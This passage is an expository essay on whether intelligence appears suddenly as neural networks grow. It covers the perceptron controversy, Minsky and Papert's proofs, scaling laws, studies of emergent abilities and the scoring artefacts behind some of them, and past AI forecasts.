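The journal received that paper in April 1958. In July the US Office of Naval Research, which was funding the project, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington, where Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated version on an IBM 704 computer. After processing 30 to 40 squares, the program correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The task was easy for a perceptron because squares on the same side often overlap and so activate many of the same sensory units.

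Press reports went much further. According to the New York Times, the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second article, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* dates to 13 July, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain, and a newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, wrote of a Frankenstein monster. Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

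Some of the exaggeration came from Rosenblatt himself. The New York Times quoted him as forecasting that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. After one more step, which he called difficult, a perceptron would hear speech in one language and instantly translate it into another. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also cites him as saying that it would be possible to build conscious brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line. These reports are second-hand, but in both he promised far more in July than in his paper, where he had said that the perceptron could not handle "left of the square".

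None of these reports gives a number of units, and the forecasts concern "later" perceptrons, which need not mean larger ones. But Rosenblatt did want larger machines. His first full-scale machine, the Mark I, had 400 sensory units, 512 association units and 8 response units. It filled a room because each adjustable connection had its own motor, which turned a knob to set the weight. According to Olazaran, Rosenblatt travelled around the United States looking for engineers who could make a smaller and cheaper device. Minsky later told Olazaran that by about 1965 neural network researchers were trying to get money for "bigger machines" but did not seem to be making progress.

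### What one layer cannot compute

A function called exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose a response unit receives the two inputs directly, through weights w₁ and w₂, and fires when the total reaches its threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

1. With both inputs off, it stays silent, so 0 < θ.
2. With only the first input on, it fires, so w₁ ≥ θ.
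3. With only the second input on, it fires, so w₂ ≥ θ.
4. With both inputs on, it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Conditions 2 and 3 together give w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts condition 4. No weights can meet all four conditions, so the learning rule would keep making corrections forever.

Rosenblatt's full perceptron design can compute exclusive-or, which popular histories often present as the problem that defeated the perceptron. A review by J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or as an example in 1961. To compute it, the design needs an association unit that fires only when both inputs are on. If that unit has a weight of −2, each input has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the total is 1 with one input on and 0 with both on, as required. However, this association unit has to receive signals from every point on the two-point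 retina.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked how such requirements grow as the retina gets larger. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of points are on. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its association units receives signals from every point on the retina.

Their other main example was connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof is easiest to follow for a perceptron in which each association unit receives signals from only a small region. It uses figures made of three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar stands alone and the figure is in two pieces. If one link goes to the top bar and the other to the bottom, all three bars form one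 piece.

Suppose the perceptron should fire only for figures in one piece. The figure starts with both links at the top, where the perceptron's total must be below the threshold. Moving either link alone to the bottom must raise the total to the threshold. No association unit is large enough to cover both ends, so moving both links raises the total by the sum of the two increases. This puts the total above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly fires for a figure that is not in one piece. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

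This proof does not depend on the number of association units, so it holds for a thousand units or a trillion. A project that stops before reaching its threshold leaves that threshold untested, but this proof shows that no number of units is enough unless each unit can also receive signals from a wider area.

They proved a similar result for units that receive signals from a limited number of points anywhere on the retina. On a 100-by-100-point retina whose edges wrap around, recognising connectedness requires association units that each receive signals from many hundreds of points. An association unit in the Mark I received signals from at most 40. There are more than 10⁴²⁰ ways to choose even 200 points out of 10,000, so random wiring is very unlikely to include the right combinations.

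The weights can also become impractical, because for some tasks the ratio of the largest to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. Even if the ratio only doubled with each point, it would reach about a million at 20 points, which is too wide a range for a knob turned by a motor. Learning time can also grow faster than exponentially, so a guarantee that the machine will eventually find the right weights may have no practical value.

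Despite these results, perceptrons can recognize some properties that look complicated, such as whether a figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. A figure is convex if every point on a straight line between two of its points also belongs to it, so a perceptron can check this with association units that each receive signals from only three points. Whether a perceptron can recognize a property depends on whether small, independent pieces of evidence add up to the answer.

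Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof for networks with several layers of adjustable connections. Their "intuitive judgment" was that adding layers would be "sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting this as an important research problem. They also reported, summarizing other people's experience, that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and that greater size and running time had not usually helped much.

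### A real threshold, for memorising

A perceptron does change suddenly with size in one respect. In the early 1960s, the electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and his group at Stanford built their own single-layer networks. Olazaran reports that they found such a network could learn, on average, about two random patterns per weight. Thomas Cover published the exact count behind this figure in 1965.

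Take P points in general position, which means that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. Each point can have the label yes or no, so there are 2ᴾ possible labellings. A unit with N weights, counting its threshold as one of them, can fit this many:

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For exclusive-or there are four points and three weights, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3), or 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are exclusive-or and its opposite.

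When there are exactly two points per weight, the unit can fit exactly half of the labellings. On either side of this point, the change becomes sharper as the number of weights grows:

| Weights | Share fitted at 1.8 points per weight | At 2 points | At 2.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 50% | About 0.001% |

A perceptron's ability to fit random labels jumps as it gets larger. Suppose we have 1,000 points with random labels and keep adding inputs, each with its own weight. The chance that some setting of the weights fits every label is below 0.1 per cent with 450 weights and above 99.9 per cent with 550. This threshold is much more precise than any of the claims about general intelligence, because we know what has to grow, how large it must be and why the jump happens.

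But the ability that appears is only memorisation. The labels are random, so there is no pattern to learn, and a list of the points and their labels would do just as well. Fitting them all does not help predict the label of the next point. The threshold is also a ratio of examples to weights, so twice as many examples need twice as many weights, and no network of fixed size is enough for any number of examples. Nor is the process self-sustaining, since memorising 1,000 random labels does not help the unit learn another 1,000.

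### How the dispute closed

By the time *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, the main neural network projects were already in trouble. Researchers knew that a network with more layers could compute functions such as exclusive-or, but they had no reliable way to train the earlier layers because they could not tell which hidden connections had caused a wrong output. Rosenblatt listed this among 15 open problems in 1962. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

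Widrow's group moved on to antennas and other signal processing, where a single unit with their learning rule worked very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the largest of the early machines, was running out of funding and switched to robots that reasoned with symbols. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

Money and rivalry also played a part. Rosenblatt and Minsky had been at high school together in New York, and people remembered their public arguments at conferences as entertainment. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, and said he and Minsky thought neural network research was wasting funding and effort.

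In a later article, Olazaran argued that people came to accept an "official interpretation" in which the book had shown that researchers should abandon neural networks altogether. He attributed its acceptance to the growing power of symbolic AI, which uses explicit facts and rules, as Cyc does. Papert retold the neural network researchers' version in a 1988 essay, excerpted in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, and compared it to Snow White. In this version, he and Minsky showed the world a pig's heart as proof that neural networks were dead, when they had really demonstrated serious limits in networks with one layer.

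In Olazaran's theory of science, such disputes end mainly through persuasion and alliances. This helps explain why people came to treat a theorem about single-layer networks as evidence against all neural networks. But the researchers he interviewed also had a technical reason for leaving, because none of them could train more than one layer. After many failed attempts over several years, it was sensible to work on something else, but those failures did not show that the problem was unsolvable.

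### The revival of the 1980s

A practical solution became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on back-propagation, which extends Widrow's learning rule to several layers. They replaced each unit's all-or-nothing response with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. The program compares the output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and many other functions that a single layer cannot compute.

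Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 with an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*. In a new epilogue they argued that back-propagation was still a form of hill-climbing, repeatedly making small changes that improve the result. Minsky had doubted this approach since at least 1961. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, he accepted that it had one great virtue, which was that the effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But he thought that in difficult problems most small changes would make no difference, so the program would wander without finding a way to improve. He also thought better hardware alone would not help enough, because chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, more than a computer made from every particle in the galaxy could search.

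The 1988 epilogue applied this worry to size. Minsky and Papert thought admirers of back-propagation did not know how badly hill-climbing deteriorates on larger problems. In their view, success on a small problem meant little until someone had worked out how the weights and training time would grow. For example, one of the new networks used weights in the ratio 1:2:4 to tell whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical. If that pattern continues, a row of 40 digits needs some weights about 500,000 times as large as others. Minsky and Papert expected the brain's powers to come from many small, specialised networks connected in particular ways, much like the agents in *The Society of Mind*.

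Danny Hillis, a former student of Minsky's, had more reason than most people to hope that size would be enough. His company, Thinking Machines, built the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors working in parallel. He had been struck that ordinary computers became slower as they were given more knowledge, while people become faster. Cyc's problems with search were a good example of the slowdown in computers.

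In a 1988 essay on intelligence as an emergent behaviour, Hillis suggested that if thought arises from neurons as snowflakes arise from water molecules, a large enough network of artificial neurons might reach a "critical mass" and begin to think. He found this idea seductive because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it. But he objected that emergence alone does not explain how to build such a network or why it would work. Later in the essay, he tells a story in which apes copy songs from one another, and human thought grows out of the partnership between the apes and the songs. In that story, human thought requires both a large brain and something to learn from others.

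In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of vain wishes, along with finding a few simple equations for thought and writing a program that could learn from nothing. They attributed such hopes to a preference for elegant theories. They argued that faster or more parallel machines would reduce search time only by a constant factor, while the search itself often grew exponentially with the size of the problem. They accepted that enough speed might suffice for tasks with a fixed goal, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech as quickly as people talk.

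### Scoring the two sides

Neural networks later became much larger. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than 300 million times the number of association units in the Mark I. Networks like this usually predict text better as they get larger, but that doesn't establish whether particular abilities appear suddenly. The optimists were right that size matters, but a larger Mark I would not have been enough, because the successful networks also have many trained layers and learn from vast amounts of data.

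Rosenblatt's paper has proved more accurate than his publicity. It was right about diminishing returns and about the need for a design more advanced than a single trained layer. His reported forecasts that machines would recognise people and translate speech have also come true, but he was badly wrong to describe instant translation of speech as only one more step away. Nobody can judge the forecast of consciousness, because no report gives a test for it.

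Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but they apply to a kind of network that researchers no longer rely on for difficult tasks. Their judgment that more layers would be sterile was wrong, though they labelled it as a judgment and asked others to test it, which is more than most people in this dispute did. Their 1988 warning about hill-climbing was also too pessimistic. Methods based on back-propagation now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, and many of these have a fairly uniform structure instead of being collections of small specialized networks. Minsky and Papert were right to demand that researchers measure how the resources needed grow with size, and such measurements later became a standard way to plan large networks.

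Lenat and Feigenbaum were right about the need for knowledge but wrong to treat size as an alternative to it, because a network stores what it learns in its weights and needs many weights to store a lot of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum were also right to make an exception for chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second with special hardware.

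The idea of a critical mass, as Hillis described it, is too vague to score as right or wrong. His description includes no number of units and no way to recognise when a network has begun to think. None of the optimists predicted how many weights a network would need to translate or hold a conversation, so the later success of large networks does not confirm any particular threshold.

The vagueness also made it easy to dismiss the hope in larger networks too early. Bottou (2017) recalls in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)* that neural network research "died again" after the revival of the 1980s and returned two decades later under the name deep learning. In 2000, a fair observer might have concluded that larger networks had failed a second time, although nobody had yet trained one close to the size of those that later succeeded.

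## Experiments on whether abilities jump as neural networks grow

In 1988 Hillis could only wonder whether a large enough network would reach a critical mass, because nobody could build one. Researchers can now train the same design at many sizes, give every version the same tests and look for a jump, which nobody did with AM or Cyc. Some skills appear abruptly in these experiments, while others only seem to because of how researchers score the answers. Researchers have not found a size at which many skills appear together in any of these experiments.

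### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, about 0.7 if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the average loss to the network's size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training.

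Most scaling laws are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) summarises their history. Hestness and colleagues found such laws in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues extended them in 2020 to language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the 2020 law had greatly underestimated the data needed for the best training.

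In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured a scaling law on seven models from Pythia, a public family of language models. Loss was proportional to N^−0.083, where N is the number of weights, so a model ten times as large has about 17 per cent less loss. The largest model did not fit the curve, and they left it out of the calculation.

A smooth scaling law for average loss is compatible with sudden jumps in particular skills. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a model could go from guessing to perfect arithmetic with hardly any change in its average loss.

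### Reports of sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent jumps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. These are some of their examples, with the smallest model that showed each ability:

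| Ability | Model | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems with written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
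| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The largest model in the table has 13,500 times as many weights as the smallest, so these abilities have no common threshold. The size at which a given ability appears can also change. Instruction training improved one family of models only when they had about 100 billion weights, but soon afterwards another team got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues expected this, and wrote that they were not claiming any particular size was necessary.

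The last row shows that a failure at one size can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that the design or the training goal might be the cause and proposed a different kind of network. PaLM later succeeded with much the same design at three times the size. However, the score jumps between the PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, and two points don't show how sudden the change was.

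### How a score can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If the test gives a mark only when the whole answer is right, the model earns it with probability p¹⁰. If the test instead counts wrong symbols, the expected score is 10(1 − p), which changes linearly with p.

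| Chance that each symbol is right | Chance of full marks | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes most of its progress, but its marks stay low. They then rise from 11 to 90 per cent while p rises by less than 0.2. Someone who saw only the middle column could easily think the model had suddenly learned the task.

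A short test strengthens the effect. At p = 0.5 a model gets about one answer in 1,000 completely right, so it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family a longer arithmetic test, every model did better than chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. When they scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the jumps became smooth improvements.

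They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92 per cent of those jumps occurred under two scores, one for choosing the right option and one for matching the whole answer exactly. This figure alone is weak evidence, since those may be common ways to score a test. Stronger evidence came from the LaMDA models, which lost their jumps on multiple-choice tasks when the team used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing sharp scores.

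Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models that scored no better than chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it does not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution also improve suddenly.

A jump in an all-or-nothing score can still matter in practice. A payroll program that gets one digit wrong in every sum is useless, but one that gets 90 per cent of sums right might be useful with some checking. The arithmetic shows that usefulness can jump in this way without a sudden change inside the network, and that a better metric could have given warning of the jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that larger models perform better but that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

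### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of ability against size show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

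At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The probability of success rose fairly gradually as models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size.

Suppose the chance of success is 20, 50 and 80 per cent at three increasing sizes, and a laboratory trains one model of each size. Its graph has a 64 per cent chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump is equally likely to come at the second size or the third, so two laboratories could report different thresholds for the same ability without either making a mistake.

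Zhao and colleagues also checked whether scoring had created the two groups. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst symbol in each answer, which varies continuously, and the groups remained. This is a problem for the view that a better scoring method always removes the jump.

The experiments did show a threshold, but it was far below the size at which most models succeeded. With eight attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use) in each layer, some models learned the task once they had three layers. One-layer models always failed on the longer numbers, regardless of width. This design therefore has a minimum size for this task, but above it success depends partly on luck.

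In a second experiment, the team partly reset a language model with half a billion weights and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 random resets for each mixture. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the right format. At 10 per cent the models split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all scored about 25 per cent or better, 25 per cent being the score expected from guessing among four options. Greater size had much the same effect as more questions, since a model three times as large reached that level every time with only 10 per cent.

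### Abrupt learning during training

Other experiments keep the size fixed and follow one network as it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a well-known example that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model can predict C by finding the earlier A B and looking at what came next. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models became much better at using earlier text in that period, but the overall loss curve had only a small bump.

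Models with one layer never developed this skill. But when the researchers changed the design so that one layer could do the work of two, one-layer models acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The apparent minimum number of layers was therefore partly due to the design.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The models had to continue a repeated list, complete a pattern, or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. For each model, the team searched for the earliest copy saved during training that gave the right answer.

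The skills appeared at different times in different runs and never appeared in some small models. Larger models usually learned them earlier and more reliably. On the repeated list, all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded. The probability of the right token typically jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, which were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

Probability is a continuous score, but it can still make early progress hard to see. If the loss on a token falls from 10 to 5, the token's probability rises only from about 0.005 to 0.7 per cent, a change too small to notice on most graphs. The jump in probability is therefore not conclusive evidence by itself that the ability jumped.

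The team's test of the cause is stronger evidence. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy that could do the task and put them into the previous copy, leaving its other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy could evidently already do much of the rest of the computation but was attending to the wrong tokens. Some improvement was likely because the team had picked the heads with the largest effects on the same example, but the size of the improvement suggests that the earlier copy had failed because it hadn't found the right pattern.

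They also built a task with a known pattern. A network received 16 random binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each indicating whether an odd number of three particular input digits were 1. This function is parity, which Minsky and Papert used against the perceptron, but here it applied to a small hidden selection of digits. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply as the network found the right three digits for one of the outputs.

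Parity illustrates why learning can be abrupt. If the network has found two of the three relevant digits, the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even, so partial knowledge doesn't improve its predictions. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right digits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Without that bias, and with 32 digits instead of 16, networks learned almost no versions of the task within 10,000 steps.

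These experiments explain some jumps in simple skills, but they cover only language models with fewer than a billion weights. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether the explanation extends to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) is much weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained a network with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one letter at a time. They tracked word length, vocabulary and the number of correct words, and found a point in training at which fragments turned into coherent words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. But a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right. If each letter has a 70 per cent chance of being right, a five-letter word has a 17 per cent chance, and if each letter has a 90 per cent chance, the word has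 a 59 per cent chance. Part of the transition could therefore come from the same arithmetic as in Schaeffer's examples. The experiment also varied training time, not network size, so it cannot locate a size threshold.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues offered a way to reconcile sudden skills with smooth scaling laws. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some skills are useful in almost every sentence, others very rarely, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Their argument has three steps:

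1. The k-th most useful skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.
2. A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on the share of the text that needs one of the others.
3. Adding up the shares for all the missing skills gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss above its minimum follows a power law.

With α = 0.4, a network that has the first 10 skills lacks the skill needed for about 31 per cent of the text. This falls to about 13 per cent with 100 skills and about 5 per cent with 1,000. The hundredth skill matters for only about one token in 2,000, so the average loss barely changes even if the network learns that skill in an instant. If each skill also takes up about the same number of weights, the loss falls smoothly as the network grows.

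Michaud and colleagues tested whether abilities jump with network size, using 500 small parity tasks, some much more common than others. They trained networks with 10 to 500 units in the middle layer. For each task, networks below roughly a certain size failed and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss over all 500 tasks followed a power law.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat later trained a network on 64 parity tasks. They found that it learned each task abruptly, usually starting with the more common ones. The combined loss fell more smoothly, with a drop 22.6 times as wide as that for a typical task.

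Results on real text are less clear. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. The loss dropped at a single model size for some tokens, but fell at several sizes for most. They suggest this is because most predictions use many skills at once. That is possible, but gradual improvement in a single skill would produce the same pattern, so the evidence that language divides into all-or-nothing skills is still tentative.

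Conversely, gradual changes inside a network can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which many attention heads slowly came to act like induction heads and their combined effect was sharp. Another example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. In networks that learned clock arithmetic, the general method had developed gradually throughout, and the sudden improvement came when it was complete and the network dropped what it had memorised. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports similar hidden progress in networks that had no memorising stage.

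### Telling a change of mechanism from an effect of scoring

Because sudden behaviour can have gradual causes, a graph of test scores is not enough to establish that something inside the network changed suddenly. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proposes checking the score, the selection of examples, the prompt and the mechanism. These checks rule out different explanations:

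- **Score:** Researchers mark the same answers with a continuous score. If the jump disappears, an all-or-nothing score probably caused it.
- **Examples:** They look at separate groups of questions, because an average can hide a jump in one group or make several unrelated changes look like one.
- **Prompt:** They ask the question in different ways, since a small model may know the answer but misunderstand the format.
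- **Mechanism:** They look for a change inside the network and then add, remove or delay it to see whether the ability follows.

The mechanism check is the most demanding. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) explains why published scores cannot replace it. If the loss on a task falls smoothly towards a minimum, the network size at which it passes a chosen level depends on the curve's starting point, steepness and minimum. A change in any of these can move the apparent threshold, so the order in which abilities appear doesn't reveal the cause. According to *Coupled Scaling*, a direct test has to vary the proposed cause separately, account for tasks that depend on one another, measure the inside of the network independently of its scores, and repeat the training with different seeds.

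Baherwani and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions for simple skills. They used ten seeds, examined the attention patterns and then changed them. No comparable experiment in this literature covers an ability such as planning a long project, which would involve many more parts of a network and has no single right answer.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, using a method of analysis fixed in advance. It found no systematic relationship between model size and when the internal changes being tracked began. The estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.60 to +0.87, so the data are consistent with the changes beginning earlier, later or at the same point in larger models.

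Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside networks. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Researchers found nearly all the internal warning signs in hindsight, by studying a finished network and then searching its earlier versions.

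One method does predict abilities in advance. Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at smaller sizes, and measured how this effect changed with the amount of extra data. They could then use only small models to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This is useful, but four times is a short range. In the table from Wei and colleagues, the GPT-3 model that could add four- and five-digit numbers was trained with about 13 times as much computation as the one that could add only three-digit numbers.

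### From single skills to general intelligence

Size could still have a large effect without producing a single jump. In 2020, adding three-digit numbers was an achievement for a network with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. METR's figure for software tasks rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours.

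Better training methods, data and tools also contributed to this progress, so it does not measure the effect of size alone. Comparisons within one family of models isolate size better, and they show that it matters a great deal, even if its effect is gradual. For example, PaLM failed to compare word meanings at 62 billion weights but succeeded at 540 billion.

The experiments mostly test single skills, such as adding numbers or copying a list. General intelligence would jump only if many skills appeared at about the same network size. If each skill has its own threshold, as in the parity experiments, overall ability rises smoothly even when each skill appears abruptly.

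Many skills could appear together if they all depended on one missing part. Minniti and colleagues built a small example with 32 tasks, each combining its own part with a part that all the tasks shared. On the task they illustrate, the network learned the task's own part first, and the loss fell halfway. The loss then stayed there until the network learned the shared part, when it fell the rest of the way. Induction heads may play a similar role in language models, since using earlier text helps with many tasks. But induction heads form early in training and in quite small models, which are far from generally intelligent.

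The MMLU result is the closest thing to a general jump in the data from Wei and colleagues, because the test covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. They found it striking that models with about 10 billion weights or fewer scored no higher than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to learning the multiple-choice format. A model that has stored many facts about history gets no marks if it does not answer with a valid letter, so learning the format can raise its scores in every subject at once without adding to its knowledge of any of them.

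Shu and colleagues make a mathematical claim about intelligence in general. They define "emergent intelligence" by whether a network's performance approaches a limit as its size, data and training all grow without end. They prove conditions for this in their model, and conclude that designs like GPT-2 meet them but designs like GPT-1 do not. They do not give a number of weights at which general intelligence should appear.

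These experiments therefore support thresholds for some individual skills, at network sizes that vary with the task, the data, the design and the random seed. They provide no evidence of a threshold for general intelligence, but they do not rule one out, because nobody has measured a wide range of difficult abilities across many closely spaced sizes with repeated runs. They also do not test critical mass, because no network in them helped to build its successor.

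## Collected forecasts, and what past failures can prove

The experiments on neural networks mostly test one skill at a time. For general intelligence, the nearest thing to a large body of evidence is the set of forecasts that several researchers have collected and compared with events. These collections contain many more cases than the histories of AM, Cyc and the perceptron. However, most of the forecasts give a date but no threshold amount, so they show how well people have judged how far away general intelligence is, and bear only indirectly on whether it has a threshold.

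### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known collection of AI forecasts. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If the forecast was for a machine somewhat above or below human level, he used its date unchanged.

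The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala considered this weak evidence for the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to seem important but too late to check during the forecaster's career. They found no support for a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

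They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but this came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, so Good and four others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

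| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The AGI researchers were the most optimistic. This may be because they know the most about the subject or because optimists are more likely to choose that work, but the data are too sparse to tell which.

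Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed. They found much the same pattern as in the whole collection and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults. Grace's research project AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, rejected this inference because short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. If there is still no AI after 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed: three 10-year forecasts, two 20-year forecasts and one 30-year forecast. The failed forecasts average about 17 years and all nine average 20, even though people made the same three predictions each time. If the failed forecasts instead match the whole set, as they did in the real collection, later forecasters must have behaved differently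 from earlier ones.

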